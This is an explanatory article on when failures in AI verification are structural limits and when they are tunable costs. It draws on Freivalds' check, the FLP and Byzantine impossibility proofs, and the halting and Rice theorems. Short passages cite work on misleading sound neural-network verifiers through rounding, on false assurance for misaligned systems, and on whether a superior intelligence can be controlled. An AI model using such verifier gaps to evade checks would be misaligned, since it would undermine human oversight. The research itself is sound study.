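# Structural Limits and Tunable Parameters in AI Verification

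## What counts as a limit and what counts as a parameter

Verification means checking whether a system has a stated property, by proof, by testing or by inspecting its internals. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the property may be modest, such as an image classifier keeping its answer when a few pixels change, or very broad, such as a chatbot never helping anyone build a weapon. Attempts at verification often fail, for different reasons. A tunable parameter is a failure rate or cost that engineers can bring to the required level by using more computing power, data or labour. A structural limit is a failure that no amount of effort can reduce below the required level while the goal and the assumptions stay fixed. A structural limit usually follows from an impossibility result, which is a proof that no procedure of a stated kind can reach a stated goal under stated assumptions.

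Limits and parameters are simple enough to define, but they look much the same to people working on a project that has not yet succeeded.

### The vocabulary of checking

A verifier is the procedure, program or person that does the checking and returns a verdict. A script that runs a language model on a thousand test questions and prints "pass" is a verifier, and so is an engineer who reads the answers.

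Soundness means that the verifier never approves a system that lacks the property. A sound verifier would never approve a steering network if some view of the road could make the network steer into a wall. Tools that claim soundness sometimes have bugs, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a contest between such tools, describes a set of tasks for catching them. Every task has an input that breaks the property, and some of these inputs are chosen to be hard for the usual search methods to find. A tool that reports no such input probably has a bug.

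Completeness means that the verifier approves every system that has the property. Many fast tools are sound but incomplete. They compute a range that is sure to contain every value a network can produce, and they approve the network if the whole range is safe. *FAME* (2026) explains that when the range is too loose, the tool has to answer "don't know" about a property that holds.

Tractability means that the verifier's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system. Running a neural network once on one image is tractable, but trying every on-off pattern of its units is not, because 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

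The worst case is the hardest input or system a procedure could face. For an image classifier, a picture that an attacker has altered pixel by pixel to fool it is much closer to the worst case than a typical holiday photograph. Proofs that a problem is hard often cover only the worst case. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves one such result and adds that it does not make every specification hard to check.

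Black-box access means seeing only a system's outputs on chosen inputs, as a customer does when querying a model over the internet. White-box access means also seeing its code, weights or training data, as its developer does. Some facts about a system can be found only with white-box access. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of swapping two neurons in a hidden layer together with their connections. The swap changes the network's internal activity but none of its outputs, so no number of queries can reveal it.

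Soundness also depends on whether the system being verified matches the one deployed. Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with full-precision numbers, but the deployed copy runs on hardware that rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this difference to mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

### Failure rate as a function of budget

Let b be the budget, in processor hours, test queries or staff time, and let r(b) be the residual failure rate, meaning the share of cases a verifier still gets wrong after using b. Where the worst case matters, r(b) is instead the chance of a wrong verdict on the hardest case. The rate is meaningful only once someone has written down the property being verified. Agarwal objects to calling a system "99% aligned" (aligned meaning that it reliably pursues the intended objectives) because no one has specified the target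 that the other 1% misses.

If r(b) falls below the required level at a budget somebody can afford, the failure is a tunable parameter.

If a verifier can succeed only with computing resources that grow exponentially with the size of the system, it faces a computational barrier. For example, some neural networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. A verifier that examines every on-off pattern must check about a million patterns for 20 units, and each further unit can double that number. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means no known polynomial-time method works in all cases. The paper also cites a harsher result for one kind of transformer, the design behind language models. Verification there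 is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory needed can grow exponentially.

A failure is a structural limit if r(b) stays above some floor at every budget and that floor is above the required level. The classic example is the halting problem, the task of deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. A smaller example follows from Agarwal's swapped neurons. Suppose the property is that the first neuron in a layer responds to faces, and a coin toss decides whether a tester with black-box access receives the original network or the swapped one. The tester can only guess, so r(b) is one half however many queries the tester makes. White-box access removes the difficulty. This is a relaxation, a change to the goal or the assumptions that makes an impossible task possible.

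In a fourth case, one method has a limit, but another method could still reach the goal. A laboratory that reruns the same 1,000 test questions will never find a fault that none of them triggers, no matter how many times it reruns them, but new questions may reveal it. This case is the easiest to misread because the old method's repeated failures look exactly like those a structural limit would cause.

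Whether a failure counts as a structural limit or a shortage of computing time can depend on how the goal is worded. Agarwal proves that no verifier of alignment can be sound, general and tractable all at once, where "general" means both complete and covering every possible input. Any two of the three are achievable together. If the goal includes a polynomial deadline, this is a structural limit. Without the deadline, the barrier for ordinary feedforward networks is computing time, since Agarwal describes a sound and general procedure for them that takes too long. Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar three-way conflict and denies that it is "an engineering optimisation problem", but the paper uses "unverifiability" for two different things. Checking one fixed, finite environment is possible, though impractically slow in the worst case, while no algorithm can check all finite environments together.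 Under the r(b) scheme, only the second is a floor at every budget.

### Freivalds' check, a parameter worked in full

*Range-Arithmetic* (2025) notes that fully connected layers, convolutions and several other basic neural network operations reduce to matrix multiplication. Suppose a company rents computing from a supplier it does not trust. It sends two n × n matrices, A and B, and gets back a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. The company wants to check whether AB = C.

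The obvious answer is to recompute. The product has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the bill is n³. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper way:

1. Draw a vector x of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal chance.
2. Compute Bx, and then multiply the result by A to get A(Bx).
3. Compute Cx.
4. Reject C if the two results differ, and accept it if they agree.

The order of operations in step 2 reduces the work because the verifier never computes AB. It multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, and each product takes n² multiplications, so one round takes about 3n².

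A correct C always passes, so the check is complete. An incorrect C passes a single round at most half the time. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. With every entry of x except the j-th held fixed, row i of Dx is a constant plus d times the j-th entry. That entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two resulting values differ by d, so they cannot both be zero. At least one of the two choices therefore exposes the error.

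*Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives an example small enough to do by hand. A and B are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and both rows of C are (0, 1). The first row of D = AB − C is (1, −1) and the second is all zeros. The vector (1, 1) misses the error because the 1 and the −1 cancel, and (0, 0) misses every error. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) catch it. Two of the four possible vectors miss the error, so the bound of one half is exact here.

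One round is unreliable, but rounds are independent, so the chance of missing an error after k rounds is at most 1/2ᵏ (UIUC lecture notes, *Freivalds Trick and Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, 2019). In terms of budget, r(b) ≤ (1/2)^(b/(3n²)). After twenty rounds, the chance is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

For n = 1,000, one round of the check takes 3 million multiplications and twenty rounds take 60 million, while ordinary recomputation takes a billion. A customer who finds a one-in-a-million chance of a miss too risky can run ten more rounds, which add 30 million multiplications and reduce the chance to below one in a billion. Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap but don't close it. For n = 1,024, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives a figure of about 282 million multiplications for the method Volker Strassen found in 1969, compared with 63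 million for twenty rounds of the check. Below n = 60, the check isn't worthwhile because twenty rounds take more multiplications than the schoolbook product.

The bound holds in the worst case, however the error arose, because the only randomness is in the verifier's draw of x. But the supplier must commit to C before learning x. A supplier who knew that x would be (1, 1) could return the wrong matrix from Chen's example and pass every time. For this reason, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the check to a matrix product supplied by a language model, fixes all three matrices before the review begins. *Maverick* (2026) points out that the check saves no work when multiplying a matrix by a single vector, because checking then takes as much computation as doing the multiplication.

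The number of multiplications in a check doesn't reliably predict how long the check takes on a chip. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) timed ten rounds of the check on Nvidia's H100 processor. At n = 1,024, the check took 185% as long as the multiplication it was checking, compared with the roughly 3% predicted from the operation count. It was slower because its narrow matrices leave much of the chip idle. At n = 32,768, it took only 0.48% as long as the multiplication. The failure rate is tunable at both sizes, but the check is worth running on that chip only at the larger size.

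### Floors that belong to a method

The same problem also gives an example of the fourth case. Instead of drawing a random vector, a verifier could pick entries of C at random and recompute them. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the known methods. Each entry takes n multiplications, so at n = 1,000, 60 million multiplications cover 60,000 of the million entries. If a single entry is wrong, spot-checking misses it 94% of the time, while Freivalds' check misses it less than once in a million with the same amount of computation. Someone who had tried only spot-checking would see the failure rate hardly fall until they were recomputing almost the whole matrix, and might well conclude that finding errors in matrix products inherently takes a lot of computation.

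A theorem can lead to the same mistake. Chen proves that a check which uses no randomness and is right on every input needs, up to a constant factor, at least n^ω steps, where ω is the exponent that determines how the number of steps in matrix multiplication grows with n. From any such check that takes s steps, Chen derives a way to approximate the product as closely as one likes with at most 30s multiplications of a certain simple kind, so a fast check would give a fast way to multiply. Xataka reports that an OpenAI preprint of November 2026 puts ω at exactly 9/4. If that value is right, as Chen assumes, a check without randomness needs at least on the order of n^2.25 steps, compared with n² for a round of Freivalds' check. Whatever ω turns out to be, a check without randomness that takes fewer steps than Chen's bound allows gives a wrong verdict on some input, and rerunning it gives the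 same wrong verdict.

This impossibility result doesn't affect the company with its rented computing, because the company can use randomness. It would apply to a customer who insisted on a failure rate of exactly zero, though even then it depends on the assumptions. Chen's proof covers all real inputs in exact arithmetic, while Bennett and colleagues list a method for integers of limited size that uses no randomness and takes about n² steps, provided that an operation on a very large integer counts as one step.

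On real hardware, Freivalds' check misses errors below a certain size. Chips round their results, so two correct computations of the same product differ slightly, and Veit's version of the check accepts any difference below a tolerance. Veit tested it by corrupting one entry at a time and running a 20-round check 40 times for each error size. The check missed every error at half the tolerance or less and caught every error at one and a half times the tolerance. More rounds do not help catch the small errors, because every round applies the same tolerance. Higher precision should help, because less rounding noise allows a tighter tolerance.

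### Why the label matters

Mistaking a limit for a parameter wastes the budget and may do greater harm by misleading readers. If the tester with the swapped neurons runs another million queries, the report gets longer but the verdict is still no better than a coin toss. Readers will probably take the longer report as stronger evidence. Agarwal calls a certificate that is sometimes given to a misaligned system false assurance, and argues that it may be worse than no certificate because it discourages further investigation.

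The opposite mistake, treating a parameter as a limit, is harder to notice because nobody writes up the work that a team decided not to do. A manager who had read only Chen's theorem could cancel a project to verify outsourced matrix products, though the method that would have made it work was published in 1977. Agarwal notes that the proof concerns formal certificates, and that checks over a bounded set of inputs or with a stated probability of error remain available. When the computation needed grows exponentially with network size, a team can make either mistake. It may treat the barrier as a parameter and find that next year's larger budget covers only a few more units of the network, or treat it as a limit and never check the small networks it could verify today.

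## What an impossibility result rules out

People who repeat an impossibility result tend to leave out some of its conditions, such as the restriction of Chen's theorem to checks without randomness. People have long misread results in similar ways in physics and in distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages.

### A hundred proofs in distributed computing

In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) tried to collect every impossibility proof in the field and found more than a hundred. She concluded that they all rest on the same idea, that a computer in a network can act only on the information it receives, so it behaves the same way whenever it receives the same information. To prove a task impossible, one constructs two situations that give some computer the same information but require different actions.

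Lynch asks what good impossibility results are, since they don't let computers do anything new. Her first answer is that they show when to stop trying to devise or improve an algorithm. She adds that most developers of real systems will carry on anyway, not necessarily out of obstinacy, because their goals usually have some flexibility. A team that cannot have a guarantee may settle for a system that works with high enough probability, and the theorem then mainly makes the team state more exactly what its system does. She recalls one group of designers who thought their system guaranteed a certain behaviour and were surprised to learn that it was impossible. They kept the project and clarified their claims.

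The proofs also make assumptions explicit, because nobody can prove that no algorithm exists without defining what counts as an algorithm and as success. Lynch and two colleagues proved that computers cannot deliver messages reliably over a certain kind of unreliable channel if their packets carry only a limited number of different labels. The proof relied on a limit on how many packets each message takes in the best case. Other researchers then found an algorithm that works without that condition, although it needs more and more packets for each successive message. Lynch doubts that a network designer would have thought to mention the condition.

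Some impossibility proofs have prompted people to look for ways round them. Lynch notes that researchers produced many randomised algorithms to escape limits already proved for algorithms without randomness.

Intuition is a poor substitute for a proof. Lynch admits that her guesses about how a question would turn out were wrong about half the time. One of those questions concerned mutual exclusion, the problem of getting n programs to take turns with something only one can use at a time, such as a printer. The programs coordinate through a single shared variable, and the question is how many values it must be able to hold. She and her colleagues had proved that it needs at least n/2 values if no program may wait forever (with a restriction on what the programs may remember), and they were trying to raise that bound to n. It seemed very unlikely that n programs could take fair turns with fewer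 than n values. Then they found an algorithm that needed only about n/2, or about 50 for 100 programs. They found it through their failed attempts at the proof, because the reasons each attempt broke down suggested what a working algorithm would need.

If a leading researcher on impossibility proofs guesses no better than chance, a strong feeling that a verification task is impossible is weak evidence that it is. But researchers presumably choose questions whose answers are hard to guess, and intuition may do better on the rest.

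### No-go theorems in physics

Physicists call their impossibility results no-go theorems. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) describes such a theorem as a contradiction between a goal and the elements of a derivation. Those elements are some physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent them, and a framework, such as a particular physical theory. The goal is sometimes combined with background beliefs about physics that are much better supported. These cannot all hold, but the theorem doesn't determine which one to give up. Physicists have often given up the goal, since it is the only element not yet established. Dardashti thinks they have often done so too quickly, and that a no-go theorem is at first more useful as a guide to where to look next than as a reason to stop looking.

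In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that quantum mechanics could not be completed by adding hidden variables, which are unobserved quantities that would fix the outcome of every measurement. Three years later Grete Hermann objected that the proof assumed what it set out to show. Her objection had so little effect that in 1963 two physicists, unaware of it, called von Neumann's answer rather decisive. In 1966 John Bell showed that the formal proof does not justify the informal conclusion, and he later called the proof foolish. Working hidden-variable theories exist. But Dardashti notes that the argument has not ended, because in 2010 Jeffrey Bub argued that Bell had misread von Neumann and that the theorem does establish something important.

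In a second case that Dardashti follows in detail, the weak point was a mathematical assumption. Physicists in the 1960s hoped to merge the symmetries of space and time with the internal symmetries that relate types of particle to one another. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five listed conditions, that the two kinds can coexist only if neither affects the other. Most work on the problem stopped. Between 1971 and 1974 three groups with other aims combined the two kinds in what physicists now call supersymmetry, and none of their original papers mentioned the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had also taken for granted that the symmetries must be represented by a Lie algebra, the standard structure for continuous symmetries. The three groups used a more general structure, a graded Lie algebra, which had been in the mathematical literature since the mid-1950s.

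This account applies only partly to computing. Dardashti observes that mathematicians seldom disagree about what a theorem implies, and theorems about computers are mathematics. Hidden premises are also less likely in a field where papers state their models in full, though the packet-label proof shows that an essential condition can look like a technicality. Misreadings are more likely when someone applies a theorem to an actual machine, because the theorem's assumptions then become factual claims that may be false. Engineers can sometimes change the conditions a theorem assumes, for example by buying a faster network to reduce message delays, whereas physicists cannot change the symmetries of space and time.

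Lynch values impossibility results partly because they show researchers when to stop looking for a solution, while Dardashti thinks they are an unreliable reason to stop research. The two views are compatible, because a proof rules out only an algorithm that meets the stated goal in the stated model. Researchers can still look for something else that would serve the same purpose.

### Agreement when one computer may crash

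In the consensus problem, several computers each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on the same value. The problem arises, for example, when a database transaction must go through on all of several machines or on none. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol (one that doesn't use randomness) can guarantee agreement if messages may take any length of time and one computer may crash. According to *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (The Paper Trail, 2008), the theorem, known as FLP after its authors, settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), Lynch recalls that some leading researchers couldn't quite believe the result and went over the proof several times.

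Suppose three computers must agree on 0 or 1, and A starts with 0 while B and C start with 1. If each waits for both of the others' votes before taking the majority, one crash leaves the other two waiting forever. If each waits for only one other vote and breaks ties in favour of 0, A and B can reach different answers. A settles on 0 if B's vote reaches it first, since that makes a tie, while B settles on 1 if it hears from C first. A time limit doesn't help, because the other computers can't tell a crashed computer from a very slow one.

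The general proof starts from the assumption that some protocol always works. A situation is "open" if the computers could still end up with either value.

1. At least one starting situation is open. If none were, one could begin with a start that leads to 0 and change one computer's value at a time until reaching a start that leads to 1. At some step, changing a single computer's value would switch the outcome. But if that computer crashed before sending anything, the others would receive the same messages in both cases and would have to settle on the same value.
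2. The protocol always finishes, so at some point the situation stops being open. The proof shows that this comes down to a single computer, p, and to which of two messages it receives first. If the messages went to two different computers, either order of delivery would lead to the same situation, so the order couldn't decide anything.
3. Now let p fall silent at that point. The others must finish without it, since the protocol is supposed to survive one crash. But p may only be slow, and it may already have received the two messages in either order. Whichever value the others settle on, there is a possible run in which p has already committed the system to the opposite one.

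Any protocol that never produces disagreement must have at least one possible run that never finishes. This is a worst-case result. Such a run occurs only if the delays repeatedly fall in exactly the wrong way, and the theorem does not establish how often this happens.

### Ways round the theorem

In 1983 Michael Ben-Or dropped the assumption that the protocol is deterministic. In his protocol the computers exchange votes in rounds, and a computer that finds no sufficient support for either value tosses a coin to choose its next vote. Sooner or later enough of the coins match. Three coins all match one time in four, so if three computers tossed coins in every round, the chance of no match in 50 rounds would be less than one in a million. Lynch describes protocols of this kind as reaching a decision with probability one and never producing conflicting answers. The chance of still being undecided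 is a tunable parameter that shrinks the longer the computers keep going. No fixed deadline can be guaranteed for every run, because there can be any number of unlucky rounds in a row.

Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer changed the assumption about time instead. In the simplest version of their 1988 model, called partial synchrony, the network may delay messages without limit until some unknown moment, after which every message arrives within a bounded time. The computers must never settle on different values, whatever the network does, but they don't have to finish until the network has become stable.

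Lynch explains how their protocol keeps the first promise. A coordinator proposes a value and asks the other computers to lock it, and the value is final once a majority have done so. If the attempt stalls, another coordinator takes over, and it too must find a majority with no lock on a different value. Any two majorities share at least one computer, so the locks on a final value block every other value. The protocol was a forerunner of Paxos, and engineers now widely use variants of Paxos. No protocol of this kind can guarantee an answer while the network is still unstable, and this one also needs more than half of the computers to keep working.

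The goal can also be loosened. Lynch and other colleagues considered computers that start with real numbers, such as sensor readings, and may finish with numbers that differ slightly from each other. They found a protocol for this that always finishes, even with unlimited delays and some faulty computers. FLP still applies when the computers must agree exactly.

### Traitors and signed messages

A faulty computer can crash or, worse, send different values to different partners, because of a malfunction or because an attacker controls it. Researchers call the second kind of failure a Byzantine fault, after a story about Byzantine generals with traitors among them. Leslie Lamport, Marshall Pease and Robert Shostak began work on the problem with aircraft altimeters in mind, where one instrument might give false readings. They proved that reaching agreement despite t faulty computers takes at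 least 3t + 1 computers in total. Three computers are therefore too few to tolerate one faulty computer, even when messages arrive on time, but four are enough.

Lynch, Michael Fischer and Michael Merritt later found a short proof. They assumed that three programs, p, q and r, could cope with one traitor. Loyal computers must agree, and if they all start with the same value, they must settle on it. The three researchers then connected two copies of each program in a ring, in the order p₀, q₀, r₀, p₁, q₁, r₁ and back to p₀, with each copy's starting value as a subscript. Each copy has the same kinds of neighbour as in the original trio, so it cannot detect that it is in a ring.

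The ring looks to p₀ and q₀ like a trio in which both are loyal and start with 0, and r is a traitor imitating the other four machines, so they must settle on 0. By the same reasoning, q₁ and r₁ must settle on 1. But r₁ and p₀ are also neighbours, and the ring looks to them like a trio in which q is the traitor, so they must agree with each other. This is a contradiction, because r₁ has settled on 1 and p₀ on 0.

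Randomness helps much less here than it does with FLP, where coin tosses turn the crash problem into a matter of waiting. Lynch reports a theorem by Karlin and Yao that when there are too few computers, a randomised protocol reaches agreement with probability 2/3 at best. The failure rate is therefore at least one third at every budget, so the traitor problem remains a structural limit.

Signed messages remove this limit. In the ring proof, the traitor r imitates four computers, including copies of p and q with the other starting value. If every message carries a signature that nobody else can forge, r cannot invent messages from p and q, and the proof no longer works. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that with signed messages the loyal computers can agree on an order from one computer, however many traitors there are. When every computer starts with its own value, as in the ring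 proof, the loyal ones must still be in the majority. Signatures also add the assumption that forgery is infeasible.

Signed messages do not make agreement faster in the worst case. When Lynch first read Lamport's algorithms, she thought they took too long, because tolerating t traitors required t + 1 rounds of messages. She and Fischer spent several days alternating between designing faster algorithms and trying to prove that none existed, and they eventually proved that t + 1 rounds are necessary. Other researchers extended the bound to signed messages, and even to faulty computers that merely stop. An algorithm can do better on average by accepting a small chance of error. For example, the expected running time of Feldman and Micali's algorithm doesn't grow with the number of traitors.

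### Borrill's charge of a category mistake

*What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (Borrill, 2026) argues that the field has misread theorems like these as laws of physics, when they follow from a design choice to communicate by one-way messages that may or may not arrive. Borrill proposes replacing these messages with two-sided transactions that either complete at both ends or don't happen at all. Borrill's company, Daedaelus, is working on a network of this kind called Open Atomic Ethernet.

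Part of the argument is uncontroversial. Borrill accepts that the theorems are correct within their models, and Dardashti would agree that a correct theorem leaves open which assumption to give up. Borrill (2026), in *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet*, says that the new design avoids the FLP result because its links deliver messages within a known time. But Fischer and colleagues already noted in the abstract of their FLP paper that solutions were known for networks with bounded delays. *Background and Intellectual Development* (2026), a supplement to the category-mistake papers, also concedes that existing systems work because their assumptions hold well enough at the scales where they operate.

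The stronger claims are harder to defend. Borrill writes that the FLP proof requires the ability to "lose" a message that a computer has already sent. But in the FLP model, every message eventually arrives. Lynch also notes that the result holds even if a computer can broadcast to all the others in one indivisible step. The proof depends on unlimited delay combined with a possible crash.

Borrill's treatment of the Two Generals problem has a similar weakness. Two generals must attack together or not at all, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Suppose some exchange of messages were enough, and take the shortest one. The last messenger might not arrive, and the general who sent him would never know, so the plan must work without that message. But then a shorter exchange would have been enough, which is a contradiction, so no exchange is enough. Borrill attributes this result to unlimited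 delay, whereas Lynch attributes it to uncertain delivery. A two-sided transaction still consists of signals on a cable, and if noise can destroy the last signal, the two ends are in the generals' position. Borrill answers that every exchange completes within a known time, so silence has a definite meaning, but this assumes the guaranteed delivery that the generals lack.

The third target is the CAP theorem, under which a system cannot both keep all its copies of the data consistent and answer every request while its network is split. According to Borrill, a transaction across the split doesn't happen, so the copies stay consistent and both sides remain available for local work. But the user who asked for that transaction is still refused, which is the loss the theorem predicts. In the essay on Open Atomic Ethernet, Borrill grants that a cut cable still splits a network and claims only that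 the design would make splits rarer and shorter. Such a design may be worth building, but anyone who claims to have escaped an impossibility result should show that the new design removes the difficulty and doesn't just assume it is absent.

### The order of the quantifiers

To say that no verifier works for all systems is to say that every verifier fails on some system, though different verifiers may fail on different systems. This is a much weaker claim than saying that no verifier works for one particular system.

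FLP is a result of the first kind, since every protocol has some pattern of delays and crashes that defeats it. In one very simple protocol, every computer waits for computer 1 and adopts its value, and a second protocol does the same with computer 2. Each fails if the computer it depends on crashes too early. But at most one computer crashes, so in every possible run at least one of the two protocols would have succeeded. The designer, however, has to choose a protocol before knowing which computer will crash.

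The same holds for theorems about checking programs. Rice's theorem, for example, rules out a method that decides a question about behaviour correctly for every program, but people often prove properties of particular programs. Gumbau Mezquita uses "unverifiability" both for one environment and for all environments together, and these two uses differ in the same way.

For any one system and any yes-or-no property, either a verifier that approves everything or one that rejects everything gives the right verdict. The claim that no verifier can be right about a particular system is therefore false if taken literally. People who make this claim usually mean that nobody could justify the verdict. A theorem about all systems doesn't establish that, and showing it requires a separate argument about what evidence or proof is available for the system in question.

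The order of the quantifiers also corresponds to the order in which people act. If an adversary can choose the system after studying the verifier, we should expect the failures that the theorem guarantees. But a developer who picks the verification method first and then builds a system to suit it may never encounter a hard case.

### Five kinds of impossibility result in AI

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects theorems and conjectures relevant to AI and sorts them by what makes the task impossible.

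| Category | What makes the task impossible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A finite set of rules cannot settle every question in a larger domain | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Behaviour alone doesn't separate what an agent prefers from how it plans |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many different explanations | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm does equally well |
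| Trade-offs | Desirable properties conflict with one another | No voting method has all the properties on Kenneth Arrow's list |
| Intractability | The task takes more time, memory or other resources than anyone has | Approximating some deep neural networks with shallow ones takes exponentially many parameters |

The category of an impossibility result gives a first hint about what extra effort can achieve. More data of the same kind never resolves indistinguishability, as with swapped neurons that a tester with black-box access cannot detect, but further assumptions or a different kind of access might. Results about induction usually weaken under the assumption that the problem has some structure, and Brcic and Yampolskiy list several such exceptions. With a trade-off, one can only choose which property to give up.

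The entries in the survey vary in strength. Of the 44 in the main table, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark seven as unproven, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of success becomes unreliable once people aim at it. They mark five more as not rigorous, including three new results of their own. They also warn that some of the theorems are very narrow or depend on unstated assumptions.

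Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of safety, while probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. The first claim goes further than the theorems. Results such as Rice's rule out a general method that works for every system, but a particular system may still have a safety proof. Their other reason is that AI systems operate in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. This applies to every AI system, but also to bridges and aircraft.

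Yampolskiy argues that humanity cannot safely keep control of a superior intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the proof covers only explicit control, in which the machine carries out orders literally, and that it relies on paradoxical orders that refer to themselves. The same proof would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves, which they take as a sign that the definition of control needs more work.

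## Proofs that no general checker exists

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer it correctly in every case. Many proofs that AI verification is impossible add a few steps to Turing's argument, and those steps usually introduce the debatable assumptions.

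### The halting problem

The proof assumes that a program called Halts can read the text of any program, together with an input, and always report correctly whether the program stops on that input. It then builds a program for which Halts gives the wrong answer.

1. Write a program called Contrary that takes the text of some program p as its input.
2. Contrary runs Halts to find out whether p would stop if p received its own text as input.
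3. If the report is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the report is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
4. Give Contrary its own text. If Halts reports that Contrary will stop, it runs forever. If Halts reports that it will run forever, it stops.

Halts is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. A program can take its own text as input, just as a spelling checker can check the file that contains its own code. The argument doesn't depend on how Halts works, so a faster computer or a cleverer method doesn't help. But Contrary contains a copy of Halts, so a different checker may be right about this Contrary and fail only on a version built from its own code.

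Turing's machines have unlimited memory, unlike real computers. A computer with m bits of memory has only 2ᵐ possible states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for real computers in principle, though even 300 bits allow more states than the observable universe has atoms.

### Rice's theorem

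In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No checker can decide such a property for every program.

Take the property of sorting every list correctly, and suppose a checker could always recognise it. Anyone could then use that checker to find out whether a program a stops on an input i:

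1. Write a program T that receives a list. T first runs a on i and ignores the result, and then it sorts the list by a standard method.
2. If a stops on i, T goes on to sort every list it receives. If a runs forever, T never sorts anything.
3. Give the text of T to the checker. Its verdict on whether T sorts correctly is also the answer to whether a stops on i.

No program can decide, for every a and i, whether a stops on i, so the sorting checker cannot exist. The same construction works for other behaviour, including safety properties such as never sending out a password. Here T runs a on i and then sends the password, so T is safe exactly when a never stops on i. A perfect virus detector is impossible for much the same reason.

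Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a network command. It also doesn't cover questions about a limited number of steps, such as whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input. One can answer that by running the program and counting the steps.

### What the two proofs leave open

Both theorems allow a checker that gives correct verdicts on some programs and answers "unknown" on others. A simple one runs a program for an hour, reports "stops" if it stops, and otherwise reports "unknown". It is never wrong, and running it for longer settles more programs. On a fixed collection of programs, the share of unknowns is a residual failure rate that more effort can reduce, but over all programs it never reaches zero. A programmer can add a missing verdict to a checker as a special case, but there will still be another program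 that the improved checker cannot decide.

Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict the programming language. If every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it begins, every program in the language stops, so nobody needs to check whether it does. But the language cannot express some useful programs that always stop, including one that can run any program written in it. And even in this language, no checker can tell for every program whether it answers 0 to every input, because there are infinitely many inputs.

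### Access control

In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman published *Protection in Operating Systems*, which contains an early and influential result of this kind about security. They described an access-control system as a table. Each row stands for a subject (a user or a running program), each column for something a subject may act on, and each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". Commands change the table. One might check that Alice owns a file and then give Bob the right to read it. Others create or remove rows and columns.

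An administrator would like to know whether some sequence of commands could ever put a right into a cell that didn't have it before. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman called a system safe if this cannot happen, and they proved that safety is undecidable in general. Their proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple model computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and a right that the subject holds over itself stands for the symbol on that square.
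2. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. One more right marks the machine's position and current state.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for the right symbol and state and then replaces them. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.
4. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine stops.

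A checker that decided safety for every table and every set of commands would therefore decide halting.

The same paper showed that safety becomes decidable under certain restrictions. One is to limit each command to a single elementary change, but then no command can both create a file and make its creator the owner. Another is to prevent commands from creating anything, though the check can be extremely slow.

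At about the same time, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder found a more useful restriction, the take-grant model. It replaces freely written commands with four fixed rules. A subject with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can pass any of its own rights to the other. The remaining two rules let a subject create new subjects or objects and give up rights.

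Suppose Xavier can take rights from Yolanda and can read a file, while Yolanda has no rights over Xavier. Yolanda can still gain the right to read the file with Xavier's help. She creates a new object over which she holds both take and grant. Xavier takes the grant right over that object from her and uses it to give the object the right to read the file. Yolanda then takes that right from the object. Lipton and Snyder proved that, when everything in the system is a subject, one subject can obtain a right exactly when another already has it and a chain of take or grant links, in either direction, joins the two. A computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the table.

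Take-grant systems can be checked even though they can grow without limit, because their designers fixed the rules in advance. As a result, an organisation whose policy doesn't fit the four rules cannot use the method. The verdict also assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates.

### Termination provers

A device driver, the program that operates a printer or a network card, must always finish its task and return control, or the computer may freeze. In 2006 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko presented Terminator, a tool that tries to prove that programs stop, and applied it to Windows device drivers.

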